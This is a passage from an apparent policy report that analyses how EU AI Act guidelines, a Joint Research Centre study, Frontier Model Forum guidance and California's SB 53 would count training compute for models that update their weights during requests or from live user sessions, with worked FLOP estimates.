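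The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Without further training, the model answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this to only 33.5 per cent, but adding the model's own list raised it to 39.7 per cent. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to write more useful lists, which raised the figure to 47.0 per cent. Using lists written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3 per cent.

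Learning to write self-edits took far more compute than using one. In each of two rounds of reinforcement learning, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The program tested every self-edit three times, each time training a temporary version of the model on it and testing the result. It then trained the model to write more self-edits like the best one for each passage. Each round took 750 trial updates and about six hours on two H100 chips.

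The 750 temporary versions were all discarded, but their test scores determined how the model changed. The discarded updates served the same purpose as a scoring model in ordinary reinforcement learning. So throwing away the weights from an update pass isn't enough reason to leave that pass out of the training total.

Zweiger and colleagues call the updates from self-edits "persistent", and they designed the method to let a model keep what it has learned. In most of their experiments, however, they tested each self-edit separately. When they applied several in a row, the model gradually got worse at answering questions about the earlier passages. It could take a number of edits without collapsing, but a service that kept every edit would need some protection against this forgetting.

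In these experiments a self-edit contains only training data or a few settings, such as the number of passes over the data. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines the term more broadly, as any executable procedure a system uses to modify itself, which could include arbitrary code. The training compute for a request would then depend on the code the model writes, and nobody could work it out from the developer's settings.

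### What one request costs

For a system that makes attempts, trains on some of them and then answers, the compute for one request is approximately

C = (attempts × tokens × 2N) + (update passes × tokens × 6N) + (answer tokens × 2N)

N is again the number of active parameters, and "tokens" means the length of one attempt, including the prompt. An update pass is one pass over one attempt or exercise. Training on the same material ten times, as Zweiger and colleagues did with each self-edit in their single-passage tests, counts as ten update passes.

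Suppose the programmer's assistant, which has 10 billion parameters, practises before it repairs her function. It makes 64 attempts of 2,000 tokens each, runs her tests on them and trains once on 32 of the attempts. It then processes another 2,000 tokens to write a final answer.

| Step | Training all weights (FLOP) | Training an adapter (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 attempts | 2.56 × 10¹⁵ | 2.56 × 10¹⁵ |
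| 32 update passes | 3.84 × 10¹⁵ | 2.56 × 10¹⁵ |
| Final answer | 0.04 × 10¹⁵ | 0.04 × 10¹⁵ |
| Total | 6.44 × 10¹⁵ | 5.16 × 10¹⁵ |

The request takes 161 times as much compute as her ordinary one, or 129 times with an adapter. An adapter may have only one per cent as many weights as the model, but freezing the model's own weights only reduces the compute for an update pass from 6N per token to slightly over 4N. The forward pass takes as much compute as before, and the computer still has to propagate the error back through the frozen layers to reach the adapter. Adapters save more memory than compute, which is one reason they are popular.

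Tandon and colleagues found something similar when they compared two versions of their model. One updated small adapters in every block of the network, and the other updated full-sized layers in only the last quarter of the blocks. The second version updated five times as many parameters but took half the time, because backpropagation went through fewer blocks.

A TTT-Discover run is much larger. Yuksekgonul and colleagues assume an average of 3,000 prompt tokens and 16,000 generated tokens per attempt, or 486 million tokens over 25,600 attempts. With an adapter, the assistant in the example would use about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on such a run. About 4,000 runs would match the 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP its developer used to train it. The researchers estimate that a run costs about $500.

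On AIME, TTRL went through the questions 80 times and cut off each attempt at 3,072 tokens. At most, if every attempt reached that limit, it used about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per question, 40 per cent of it to generate attempts.

The formula omits the compute used to score attempts. If a second model judges them, the formula needs another term for that model's forward passes. If scoring involves running code, it also uses CPU time, which can be substantial but is normally left out of FLOP counts for AI models. TTT-Discover allows each attempt at its mathematics problems to run for ten minutes, so one problem could take up to 178 days of CPU time, spread over many machines.

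The last term can also be zero. TTT-Discover returns the best attempt from the buffer instead of generating a final answer after training. The forward passes that produced this attempt, in round 30 for example, therefore supplied both training data and the customer's answer. Which attempt will be the answer isn't known until the run ends.

### Whether the change lasts and whom it reaches

All these systems run update passes, but they differ in persistence (whether the changed weights outlast the request) and reach (whether those weights affect the answers other users get). Tandon and colleagues similarly contrast test-time training with a chatbot that its developer updates every hour. The chatbot changes over time, but at any moment it is the same for everybody.

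| System | Do the changed weights outlast the request? | Do they reach other users? |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter for one puzzle (Akyürek and colleagues) | No | No |
| Updates while reading (Tandon and colleagues) | No, they last until the end of the text | No |
| Practice on one problem (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) | No need, since the result is a solution | No, though the solution can |
| Practice on a set of questions (Zuo and colleagues) | Yes | If the operator serves the trained model to them |
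| Self-written training material (Zweiger and colleagues) | Yes, by design | If they use the same edited model |
| Live updates at Cursor | Yes | Yes |

Compute builds up in a model only if the changes it produces are kept. Suppose the assistant gets ten million requests a day and practises on each as in the small case, training a new adapter every time with 5.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The runs would use 5.2 × 10²² FLOP a day and in less than three days would exceed the compute used to train the model. But no version of the model would have received more than its original training plus one adapter's run. The total across all runs would measure how popular the assistant is, just as total serving compute would. If the operator instead kept each change and built the next one on top of it, the model would have received the whole amount.

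Reach matters because a regulator who sets a threshold on training compute wants to know about models that many people can use, and a change confined to one customer's copy has little to do with that. A personal assistant that keeps an adapter for each customer has persistence without reach. Reach without persistence is possible too. Akyürek and colleagues also tried training a single adapter on examples from many tasks at once. If those tasks came from different customers, one customer's examples would change another's answers, even if the operator deleted the adapter a minute later. The shared adapter solved seven fewer of 80 ARC puzzles than separate adapters did, but it did better on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks.

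The boundary of a request is also not always clear. On BIG-Bench Hard, each separate adapter learned from ten examples and then answered up to 240 questions. If a customer sent those questions one by one over a month, the adapter would last a month. Tandon and colleagues also cite work on robots in which a model that kept its changes from one video frame to the next improved much more than one that started afresh on each frame. Operators may therefore want to delete changes less often, provided this doesn't cause too much forgetting.

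Deleting the weights doesn't delete everything the model learned, because the operator may keep the attempts. The 25,600 scored attempts from a TTT-Discover run would make good training data for the next version of the model. If they were used that way, the compute that generated them would eventually contribute to a lasting model that everyone uses, as it does with a Cursor session. To find out whether a request left anything behind, an auditor has to ask about the logs as well as the adapter.

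All the results in this section come from research experiments, and none shows that a company uses these methods in a commercial service. Yuksekgonul and colleagues came closest to commercial use. They ran their training on Tinker, a paid service from Thinking Machines, and published their code, so a customer with a hard problem and a few hundred dollars can do the same without the model developer's help.

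## What published rules count as training compute

Cursor, and the researchers whose systems train during a request, could log every operation their chips carry out. To get a training total from that log, they also need a rule for which operations count as training.

For years, the choice of rule made little difference to the total. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, so counting only pre-training gave nearly the right figure. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reasoning training, reward models and synthetic data (training material generated by a model), and regulatory counts often leave this compute out.

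The European Commission, a group of researchers writing for its Joint Research Centre, and an industry body have each published counting rules detailed enough to apply. A separate proposal would drop the distinction between training and inference and count all compute, including what a developer uses to serve customers. None of these counting rules mentions models that learn from their customers' sessions, so applying them to such models takes some interpretation.

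### The European Commission's two measures

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act's duties for these models. They do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and its power to fine developers was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

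An annex to the guidelines defines training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the total compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For a model that poses systemic risk, or that a developer is checking for systemic risk, it is the cumulative compute used to train the model, which is a wider measure. Developers compare the wider measure with the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. They compare the narrower one with a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it generates language, or images or video from text.

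A model can have two correct totals for training compute, depending on the measure used. The programmer's assistant from the earlier example took 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If its developer had used another 0.3 × 10²³ FLOP to generate private training text, the total would stay the same on the narrower measure but rise to 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP on the wider one, which counts that text generation.

The wider measure comes from recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act. It covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission considers a complete list impossible because methods change too fast, so it asks developers, as a general rule, to "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

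Under this rule, a developer who trains on synthetic data that the public can't access must count the forward passes that generated it, including the passes for samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count because the developer had to generate them to get those 10. If the samples are equally long, generating them takes 200 units of compute (100 samples at 2N FLOP per token) and training on ten of them takes 60 (10 samples at 6N). The total is 260 units, of which 180 went into rejected samples, compared with 60 if only the training step counted.

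A developer who builds a model from existing weights must also count the compute that trained those weights. For a service that releases several checkpoints a day, each checkpoint's total therefore includes the total of the one before.

### What the Commission leaves out

The Commission also lists compute that developers need not include in the wider measure, and warns that the list may change:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since nobody may be able to tell it apart from other public data;
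- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave);
- work that improves the model only through lessons people learn from it, such as exploratory research or a failed experiment in generating synthetic data;
- training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs;
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models;
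- recomputing activations to save memory.

The tests that Cursor runs on each new checkpoint are diagnostic, so they don't count as training compute. Zweiger and colleagues used tests of temporary versions of their model to determine what it learned next, so the compute for those tests probably counts.

The exclusion for auxiliary models covers training them but not running them. The judge's forward passes in OpenClaw-RL contribute to the served model's capabilities, so the general rule seems to include them. If the judge is much larger than the served model, judging could take more compute than the updates.

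The exclusion for recomputation most naturally refers to a memory-saving technique in which the training program deletes activations and recalculates them within the same training step. A developer might try to stretch it to cover the training program's forward pass, which repeats the serving pass partly because the server didn't store the activations. Leaving out this repeat would reduce the count for an update pass from 6N FLOP per token to 4N. But the forward pass at five o'clock is the first one in its step, and the program would need it even if a person had written the text.

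The Commission's formula for estimating compute overcounts when a model generates its own attempts during training. It multiplies the number of forward passes by the operations in a combined forward and backward pass, but generation uses only forward passes. The formula would therefore count 6N operations per generated token, where N is the number of parameters, for work that takes 2N, so the developer has to count generation separately. The Commission accepts any method that the developer honestly believes is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure.

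### Whether a reply to a customer is synthetic data

Under the Commission's rule for private synthetic data, the noon pass in the programmer's example counts as training compute if the repair is synthetic data, but the annex does not define "synthetic data".

The pass arguably counts as training compute because a model wrote the repair, the public can't see it, and it made the next checkpoint better. The general rule also depends only on whether compute contributed to the model's capabilities, regardless of why the developer used it.

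On the other side, "synthetic data" normally means material generated to train a model, and the server ran the noon pass because a customer wanted her code fixed. Recital 111 refers to activities *intended* to enhance capabilities, and it is part of the Act, whereas the general rule comes from non-binding guidelines. But the purpose isn't always so clear. Cursor releases each new checkpoint both to serve its customers and to collect fresh data for the next update.

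Counting the noon pass as training compute seems the better reading of the guidelines, because the Commission chose a rule based on contribution even though the recital contained one based on intention. A developer could still reasonably argue for leaving it out.

The rule on rejected samples makes the question much more important. If replies to customers are synthetic data, then the sessions that the developer looked at and didn't use are rejected samples, and their serving passes count too. A developer who reviews a thousand sessions and trains on one would have to add the compute for the other 999. But the Commission's reason for counting rejected samples fits a service poorly. A developer who generates 100 samples in the laboratory to find ten good ones produces the other 90 only for that purpose, while a service's unused replies went to customers who had asked for them. Counting only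 the serving passes for the selected sessions would be sensible, but the annex doesn't provide for this.

The rule also has smaller gaps. The programmer may put her repaired function in a public code repository, which makes the code public but not the session. A developer whose model practises on problems could publish all the model's attempts and so remove the compute that generated them from the total, even though the developer knows exactly which data its model wrote. The rule also covers data that the developer didn't generate, so a company that bought private session logs from another service would have to count forward passes it never ran, and would need the seller's records to do so.

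The Commission has said that it will review the guidelines as technology changes. It could settle these points then, but there is little sign that it will do so soon. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to updating even the 10²⁵ threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) gives the date of the guidelines on general-purpose AI as 18 July 2026, but this is probably an error, since the date on the Commission's own page is 18 July 2025.

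### A test based on the model's current state

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues wanted a rule that would survive new training methods. They recommend counting everything that contributes directly to parameter updates in the final deployed model. For doubtful cases they ask two questions, and a yes to either means that the computation counts:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
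2. Does it create inputs for training that are specific to this model and depend on its current state?

They apply the second question to AlphaGo Zero. The system plays games against itself, and its neural network suggests promising moves in each position. A search program follows these moves further into the game, running the network again on the positions it reaches, and produces better suggestions than the network's first ones. Training shifts the network towards the improved suggestions, and the stronger network guides the next search.

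The search took over 500 times as much compute as the training, so counting only update passes would miss 99.8 per cent of the total. Erben and colleagues include the search because its results depended on the network's abilities at that moment and would be much less useful for training a different model.

Erben and colleagues reach a different result for Tülu 405B, a language model from the research institute AllenAI. Its developers collected answers to prompts, some from other models and some from Tülu itself. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the developers paired good ones with bad ones. They then ran an earlier version of Tülu over the pairs to record the probability it assigned to each answer, and used these probabilities in training. Erben and colleagues regard the grades, the pairs and all the answers, including Tülu's own, as reusable, since another developer could train a different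 model on them. Only the probabilities are specific to Tülu, so the count includes only one forward pass to record them and one update pass, or 8N FLOP per token. The total is about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for the original model.

A coding session at Cursor resembles both cases. Like a search result in AlphaGo Zero, it soon loses its value for Cursor's training method, which needs replies from the current checkpoint. But another company could train its own model to imitate the accepted repair, just as it could reuse Tülu's answers. The noon pass therefore counts as training compute if the developer trains on the session while it is still on-policy, and probably doesn't if the developer stores it for a later model to imitate.

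The advantage of this test is that nobody has to decide why the server ran the pass. The researchers count inference scaling only when a developer builds it into training. That rule seems to lead to the same result, because in live learning the reply is used in the next update.

The test's weakness is that reusability is a matter of degree. Almost any text could teach another model something, and the study sets no threshold for how much value the text must lose before it counts as specific to one model.

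### Reusable data and small amounts

Erben and colleagues recommend leaving reusable synthetic data out of training compute, including the forward passes that generated it. They compare generating such data to preparing a dataset, because a developer can store it, sell it or use it for several models. UltraFeedback, a collection of graded answers, came from 17 models, many of them from companies that don't publish their compute.

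Erben and colleagues also think that rejected samples make a consistent count impossible. One developer may generate ten answers to get a good one and another may generate a hundred, so identical training examples can require very different amounts of compute. This is a serious problem for an outsider who has only the dataset, but a developer with complete logs can add up the forward passes, which is what the Commission asks for. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the things to count, and the Commission followed the recital on this point.

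The study's exclusions remove most of the unused sessions. Computation can be left out if its outputs never become inputs to a gradient calculation that affects the deployed model, as when the developer discards a logged session. But an attempt can affect training without being trained on. Zuo and colleagues' program trains on only half of the model's attempts but uses all of them to vote on the answer that sets the rewards. The other half therefore helps to produce a training signal that depends on the model's current state, and it should probably count under the study's test.

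To limit the paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers leave activities out of detailed tracking if these together take less than 20 per cent of total training compute, unless the regulator asks about them. The figure is slightly above the error they expect in the estimates themselves. They want developers to estimate compute both from the hardware used and from the model's size and data, and then take the geometric mean of the two results, which on average differ by a factor of about 1.4. (The annex to their study recommends the harmonic mean instead, apparently by mistake.)

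The 20 per cent limit applies to a running total, so a service can eventually exceed it. The noon pass and the five o'clock update together take 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. About 150 million such exchanges would equal 20 per cent of the compute originally used to train the assistant. The developer would have to keep at least a rough count from the start to know when it was approaching the limit.

### The industry's guidance

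The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, published its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute in 2024, before the Commission's annex. The brief recommends counting all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. It leaves out recomputation done to save memory, and it also leaves out discarded versions or branches of a model, because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Approximations are acceptable if together they change the total by less than 5 per cent.

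The brief contains nothing about inference, synthetic data or user sessions. It supports counting the five o'clock update, which is ordinary training on a version that the developer kept. It provides no basis for deciding whether to count the noon pass. Its reason for leaving out discarded branches would also apply to a discarded session, since the final model contains no information from the session either.

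Two other Frontier Model Forum recommendations affect live learning. The first counts separately trained models as one model only if the developer has also trained them together, so a judge that scores replies but never trains jointly with the assistant is a separate model with its own total. Under the second, if several variants of a model exceed a threshold, the developer would report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months. A service that releases a checkpoint every five hours would then avoid reporting almost 900 of them in six months, but if the best checkpoint isn't the last, the reported total would leave out all the training that came after it.

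### Counting all compute

The simplest rule would count all the compute used to develop and deploy a model when deciding whether it is a frontier model and has to meet the corresponding requirements. Caputo (2025) discusses this rule in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* and credits it to the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The noon pass would count whether or not the developer ever trained on it, so nobody would have to define synthetic data or trace sessions through the training pipeline.

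Caputo's main reason is that he expects developers to get more of their improvements from inference, such as long reasoning, which a rule limited to pre-training would miss. This reason is unrelated to live learning. He thinks large amounts of compute still improve capabilities fairly reliably across many fields, however developers use the compute.

Companies usually run closed models in the cloud, so Caputo suggests making cloud providers responsible for tracking inference compute. If a user's inference compute exceeded the model's training compute by a set amount, the provider would report it to a regulator unless the user was trusted or had permission. The regulator could then investigate.

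Caputo acknowledges that this monitoring would be more intrusive than checking for large training runs, because the authorities would have to learn something about what people were using the compute for. It also might not work, because if a model can do dangerous things with ordinary amounts of compute, the dangerous uses won't stand out from the safe ones. It would also miss people who download an open model and run it on their own machines. Caputo would consider such monitoring if risks rose sharply.

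Ord and others object to adding inference to a threshold because total compute also grows with popularity. If the programmer's assistant handled a billion requests a day, its total would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about eight months even if its weights never changed. A cloud provider that added up all users' requests would soon be reporting every successful product, so the trigger would have to apply to a single customer or project.

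### The rules applied to four cases

The table compares the rules on four cases. In the first, the developer serves a session and then trains on it, which takes a serving pass and an update pass. In the second, the developer logs a session and discards it, so there is only a serving pass. In the third, an update pass changes the weights for a single request, as in Akyürek and colleagues' puzzle adapters. In the fourth, an update pass makes a change that the developer keeps.

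An "explicit" verdict follows directly from the published wording, and an "inferred" verdict is an interpretation. All the verdicts assume that counting continues after release, although recital 111 refers to activities "prior to deployment".

| Rule | Served session, later trained on | Logged session, discarded | Temporary update for one request | Kept update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, ordinary models | Update pass counts (explicit); serving pass does not (inferred) | Does not count (inferred) | Probably does not count (inferred) | Counts (explicit) |
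| European Commission, systemic risk | Update pass counts (explicit); serving pass probably counts (inferred) | Unclear; counts if it is a rejected sample (inferred) | Probably does not count (inferred) | Counts (explicit) |
| Erben and colleagues | Update pass counts (explicit); serving pass counts if on-policy (inferred) | Does not count (explicit) | Does not count (inferred) | Counts (explicit) |
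| Frontier Model Forum | Update pass counts (inferred); no guidance on serving pass | Does not count (inferred) | Does not count (inferred) | Counts (inferred) |
| All compute (Caputo) | Both passes count (explicit) | Counts (explicit) | Counts (explicit) | Counts (explicit) |

Every rule counts the compute used for an update that is kept. For an ordinary model, the Commission's narrower measure probably excludes the serving pass, because the rule on synthetic data appears only under cumulative compute. If a reply from which the model learns counted as contributing "directly" to an update, the two measures would be almost the same, and the Commission would have had little reason to define both.

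Whether temporary updates count as training compute depends on what "the model" means. Erben and colleagues refer to the final deployed model, and it is hard to describe an adapter that lasts seven minutes as part of that. The Commission refers only to updates "in the model". Tandon and colleagues' system changes some of the model's own weights while it reads a text, so a literal reader could count those updates. One could also treat each altered copy as a short-lived model whose total is the original training plus one request's updates. On this view, even a long TTT-Discover run would add only about 0.02 per cent to the assistant's total. Whether to count temporary updates therefore makes little difference unless someone adds them up across all requests. If the developer saves the attempts from those requests and trains the next version on them, the attempts become synthetic data in the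 usual sense, and the Commission's wider measure includes the compute used to generate them.

Discarded sessions could change the total far more. If every unused session counted as a rejected sample, a service that logs all its traffic and trains on a small part of it would have to count almost all its serving compute as training compute. The Commission's systemic-risk measure would then give nearly the same figure as counting all training and serving compute, although the Commission has never proposed a threshold on use.

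## Whether counting stops when a model is released

The verdicts in the table hold only if training compute is still counted after release. For most models this makes little difference, because developers do little training after release. But for an assistant that gets a new checkpoint every five hours, it determines whether the training total is fixed at release or keeps growing for as long as the service runs. The European Commission's guidelines and California's law both suggest that the total keeps growing, although neither mentions models that learn from their users.

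### The words "prior to deployment"

The AI Act's duties for systemic risk apply to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

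The Commission set the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which isn't in the Act itself. It chose that figure as roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, first proposed 10²², according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The threshold is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech isn't general-purpose because it does only one thing well. A model that only suggests edits, as Cursor's Tab does, might stay outside the rules for the same reason, however much compute its updates use in total.

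Article 51 refers to the compute used for a model's training and sets no time limit. The doubt comes from the words "prior to deployment" in recital 111. Those words have two possible meanings for a model that its developer redeploys every few hours.

"Deployment" may mean the same event as placing a model on the market, which under the Act happens when a company first makes the model available in the EU. Counting would then stop at that point, giving the developer a fixed total. This suits a law under which developers are expected to know their compute in advance. But a developer could release a half-trained model, finish training it while it is in use, and leave all the later compute out of the total.

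On another reading, each checkpoint has its own deployment. The five o'clock update in the programmer's example comes after the assistant's first release but before the release of the version she uses that evening. The update is therefore "prior to deployment" of that version, and its compute counts. But each checkpoint then looks like a separate model. A service with a five-hour cycle would release about 1,750 models a year, and its developer would have to document each one separately.

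### One model throughout its life

In section 2.2 of the guidelines, the European Commission treats the whole series of checkpoints as one model. The model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes all further development by the same company, whether before or after release. The Commission defines "model" this broadly because techniques such as merging weights make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

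The AI Office originally took a different position. Its consultation draft of April 2025 set out when a company's own modifications would produce a new model. The law firm Orrick describes the change in *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft with the final text.

In section 2.3.2, the Commission tells developers whose planned total is below 10²⁵ FLOP to monitor their compute "throughout the model's entire lifecycle", so that they know if and when the total reaches the threshold. The lifecycle includes the period when customers are using the model, so this instruction would make little sense if counting stopped at release. Section 2.2 rules out treating each checkpoint as a new model. The model therefore has only one first release, but the developer has to keep adding to its total after that date.

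A running total seems the better reading of the law. Recital 111 lists what the total "includes", which leaves room for other compute, and a recital can help interpret an article but can't override it. A developer could still argue in court that the recital outweighs the guidelines, which aren't binding.

The words "prior to deployment" matter less for the 10²³ criterion. The Commission's narrower measure, which applies there, doesn't rely on recital 111. A model released just below 10²³ FLOP could therefore pass that figure through its live updates. (The programmer's assistant was already above it on release day.)

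If all the checkpoints are one model, the count continues for as long as the service runs, and a new one starts only when the developer begins a new large pre-training run. The developer must also keep its technical documentation up to date throughout. The duty to assess systemic risk is continuous too, but the Commission accepts a mix of ongoing measures and more thorough ones "at regular intervals and before key decisions". A developer with a five-hour cycle could presumably test each checkpoint briefly and do a full assessment every few months.

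The broad definition also gives older services more time. Developers who placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this date to the model's entire lifecycle. A company that released its assistant in July 2025 and has updated it every day since seems to keep the later deadline, even if training in 2026 changed the model's weights considerably.

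### When a developer knows that the total will pass 10²⁵

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". For a conventional model, the developer usually knows before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips. The Commission therefore expects developers to estimate the total training compute before the large pre-training run, and to notify it then if the estimate meets the threshold.

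When a live service keeps updating its model after release, the compute used for those updates keeps adding to the total. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, releases it, and then uses 10²² FLOP a day on updates. The total reaches 10²⁵ after 100 days, so the developer must notify by day 114 at the latest. But the Commission says a developer may have to notify earlier if it can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to meet the threshold. A developer that plans to keep updating at this rate can foresee that on release day.

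If the updates added only 10²⁰ FLOP a day, the model would take 27 years to reach the threshold, and nobody could know that the service would last that long. Between these cases, neither the Act nor the guidelines specify how far ahead a developer has to look. One workable date is the day the developer approves a compute budget that would take the total past 10²⁵. Approving that budget would be the closest equivalent to reserving chips for a pre-training run, but the Commission has not endorsed this date.

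The date also depends on the counting rule. If the inference passes that produced the training sessions count as well, each day adds a third more compute, and the model in the example reaches the threshold after 75 days. If the passes for sessions not used in training count too, the total rises with the number of customers, which the developer can't set in a budget.

The total also isn't known precisely enough to identify the day the model meets the threshold. The Commission allows a 30 per cent margin of error, which on a total of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as the model's updates use in 270 days. The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how the developer arrived at it. A developer whose total is nearing the threshold would do well to notify early and explain which doubtful operations it has counted. Early notice has little downside,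 because the duties for systemic risk apply only once the model meets the threshold.

The obligations apply as soon as the total compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that trains a model and then freezes it passes this threshold during training and can use the time before release to prepare. If the model keeps learning in deployment, the total may pass the threshold while customers are already using it.

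When the developer notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced and shouldn't count as a systemic risk. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. A model that has passed the threshold through small updates may have a good case, because the Commission compares it with the best models of the time and considers how far its compute exceeds 10²⁵. By then, the best models may have used many times as much compute.

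If the Commission agrees, the model loses its classification, but the developer must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. If the model changes several times a day, the developer would need a way to recognise when many small changes add up to a substantial one. A developer that fails to notify risks a fine, which for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

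### Training that starts from another company's weights

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published. The Commission calls a company that does this a downstream modifier. Section 2.2 covers only development by the original provider or on its behalf, so different rules apply to downstream modifiers.

A modifier takes on a provider's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats using more than a third as much training compute as the original developer as a sign of such a change. It set a relative limit because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. A modifier above the limit has to document its own changes, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it used. If the original model had systemic risk, the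 modified one does too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk.

The published facts about Composer aren't enough to tell whether Cursor's training exceeded the limit. The Cursor vice-president estimated that Cursor used about three times as much compute as had gone into the base model, but this figure is rough and may include work the Commission doesn't count. If Kimi K2.5 is not a systemic-risk model, the narrower measure applies, and the forward passes that generated Composer's practice attempts probably don't count. The question of counting after release arises only for Cursor's live updates, and their share of the compute is unknown.

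A modifier may not know how much compute the original developer used. It can get the number of active parameters from the published weights, but it usually depends on the developer for the number of training tokens. If it can't estimate the total, the Commission replaces the limit with a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. For example, if the original training took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the model has no systemic risk, the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP for a modifier that can estimate the total and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for one that can't.

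The guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification" but don't explain whether a series of modifications counts as one. Suppose a company builds on another's model and updates it every five hours, using 0.01 per cent of the original training compute each time. Each update is far below the one-third threshold, but their total would exceed it after about 23 months.

Adding up the compute from all the updates seems right. The Commission reasons that training on this scale will probably change a model significantly and use a significant amount of new data, and both remain true when a company spreads the training over 3,000 updates. The comparison is also with the original model, not the previous checkpoint. If each update counted separately, any modifier could avoid the rule by releasing its work in small pieces.

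The European Commission, however, says in its published answers to common questions that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Under a running total, any modifier that kept updating a live service for long enough would eventually become a provider, so such cases would hardly be exceptional. The answers cover the one-third rule and the two-week deadline but not repeated updates.

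Compute may also be a poor guide to how much a modifier has changed a model. Heim and Koessler's figures for tuning suggest that a modifier could change a model greatly while staying far below the one-third threshold. Much of the compute used for live updates, by contrast, may bring little improvement because user feedback is noisy.

The two EU thresholds also leave a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and publishes it, and another adds 2 × 10²⁴ through live updates. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the systemic-risk threshold. But the second company has added only 22 per cent of the original compute, so it isn't a provider under the one-third rule, and the first company's model is still below 10²⁵. Apparently neither has to notify, although the first company would have had to if it had run the same updates itself.

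Ownership can therefore change how compute is counted even when the training is identical. When Cursor trained Composer 2 on Moonshot's weights, it was a downstream modifier. For Grok 4.7, Cursor worked with the AI division of its new owner, SpaceX. Live updates to a model that the group pre-trained would fall under section 2.2, and all their compute would count toward the original model's running total.

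### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law applies to frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. (Foundation models are roughly what the EU calls general-purpose models.) Counting integer operations matters for live learning because companies often round a model's weights to small integers when they serve it.

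The statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets no cut-off at release and is clearer on this point than the AI Act. The total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the total as cumulative. The five o'clock update therefore counts, because it is reinforcement learning applied to the previous checkpoint.

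The legislature named reinforcement learning outright, and a long series of updates can be material even if each one is small. A developer would therefore have only a weak argument that one five-hour update doesn't count because the words "other material modifications" imply that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning must be material to count.

Whether the noon pass counts is less certain. The statute covers "computing for" reinforcement learning, which arguably includes serving passes when the served replies are the attempts the model learns from. But "for" may refer to purpose, and the server ran the pass for a customer. A serving pass also doesn't modify anything by itself.

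An earlier California bill on advanced AI defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained model, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A serving pass would clearly fall outside that definition. SB 53 defines neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning.

The case for counting serving passes as training compute is strongest when the model learns from the replies it served while that data is still on-policy. The case is weaker when a developer stores conversations and later uses them for ordinary fine-tuning, because preparing training text isn't normally part of fine-tuning. The wording doesn't cover use without training, so it excludes serving a model whose weights never change.

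Whether the law covers a company that builds on someone else's weights also depends on the definition of a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, or begun to, and who has used or intends to use enough computing power to meet the 10²⁶ test. The model's total includes the original training run, but the phrase "the person has used" suggests that only the company's own compute counts toward making it a frontier developer. On that reading, a company could take a model past 10²⁶ with a small amount of additional training and not become a frontier developer. The original run could also be read as counting toward the company's total, because the test itself includes that run.

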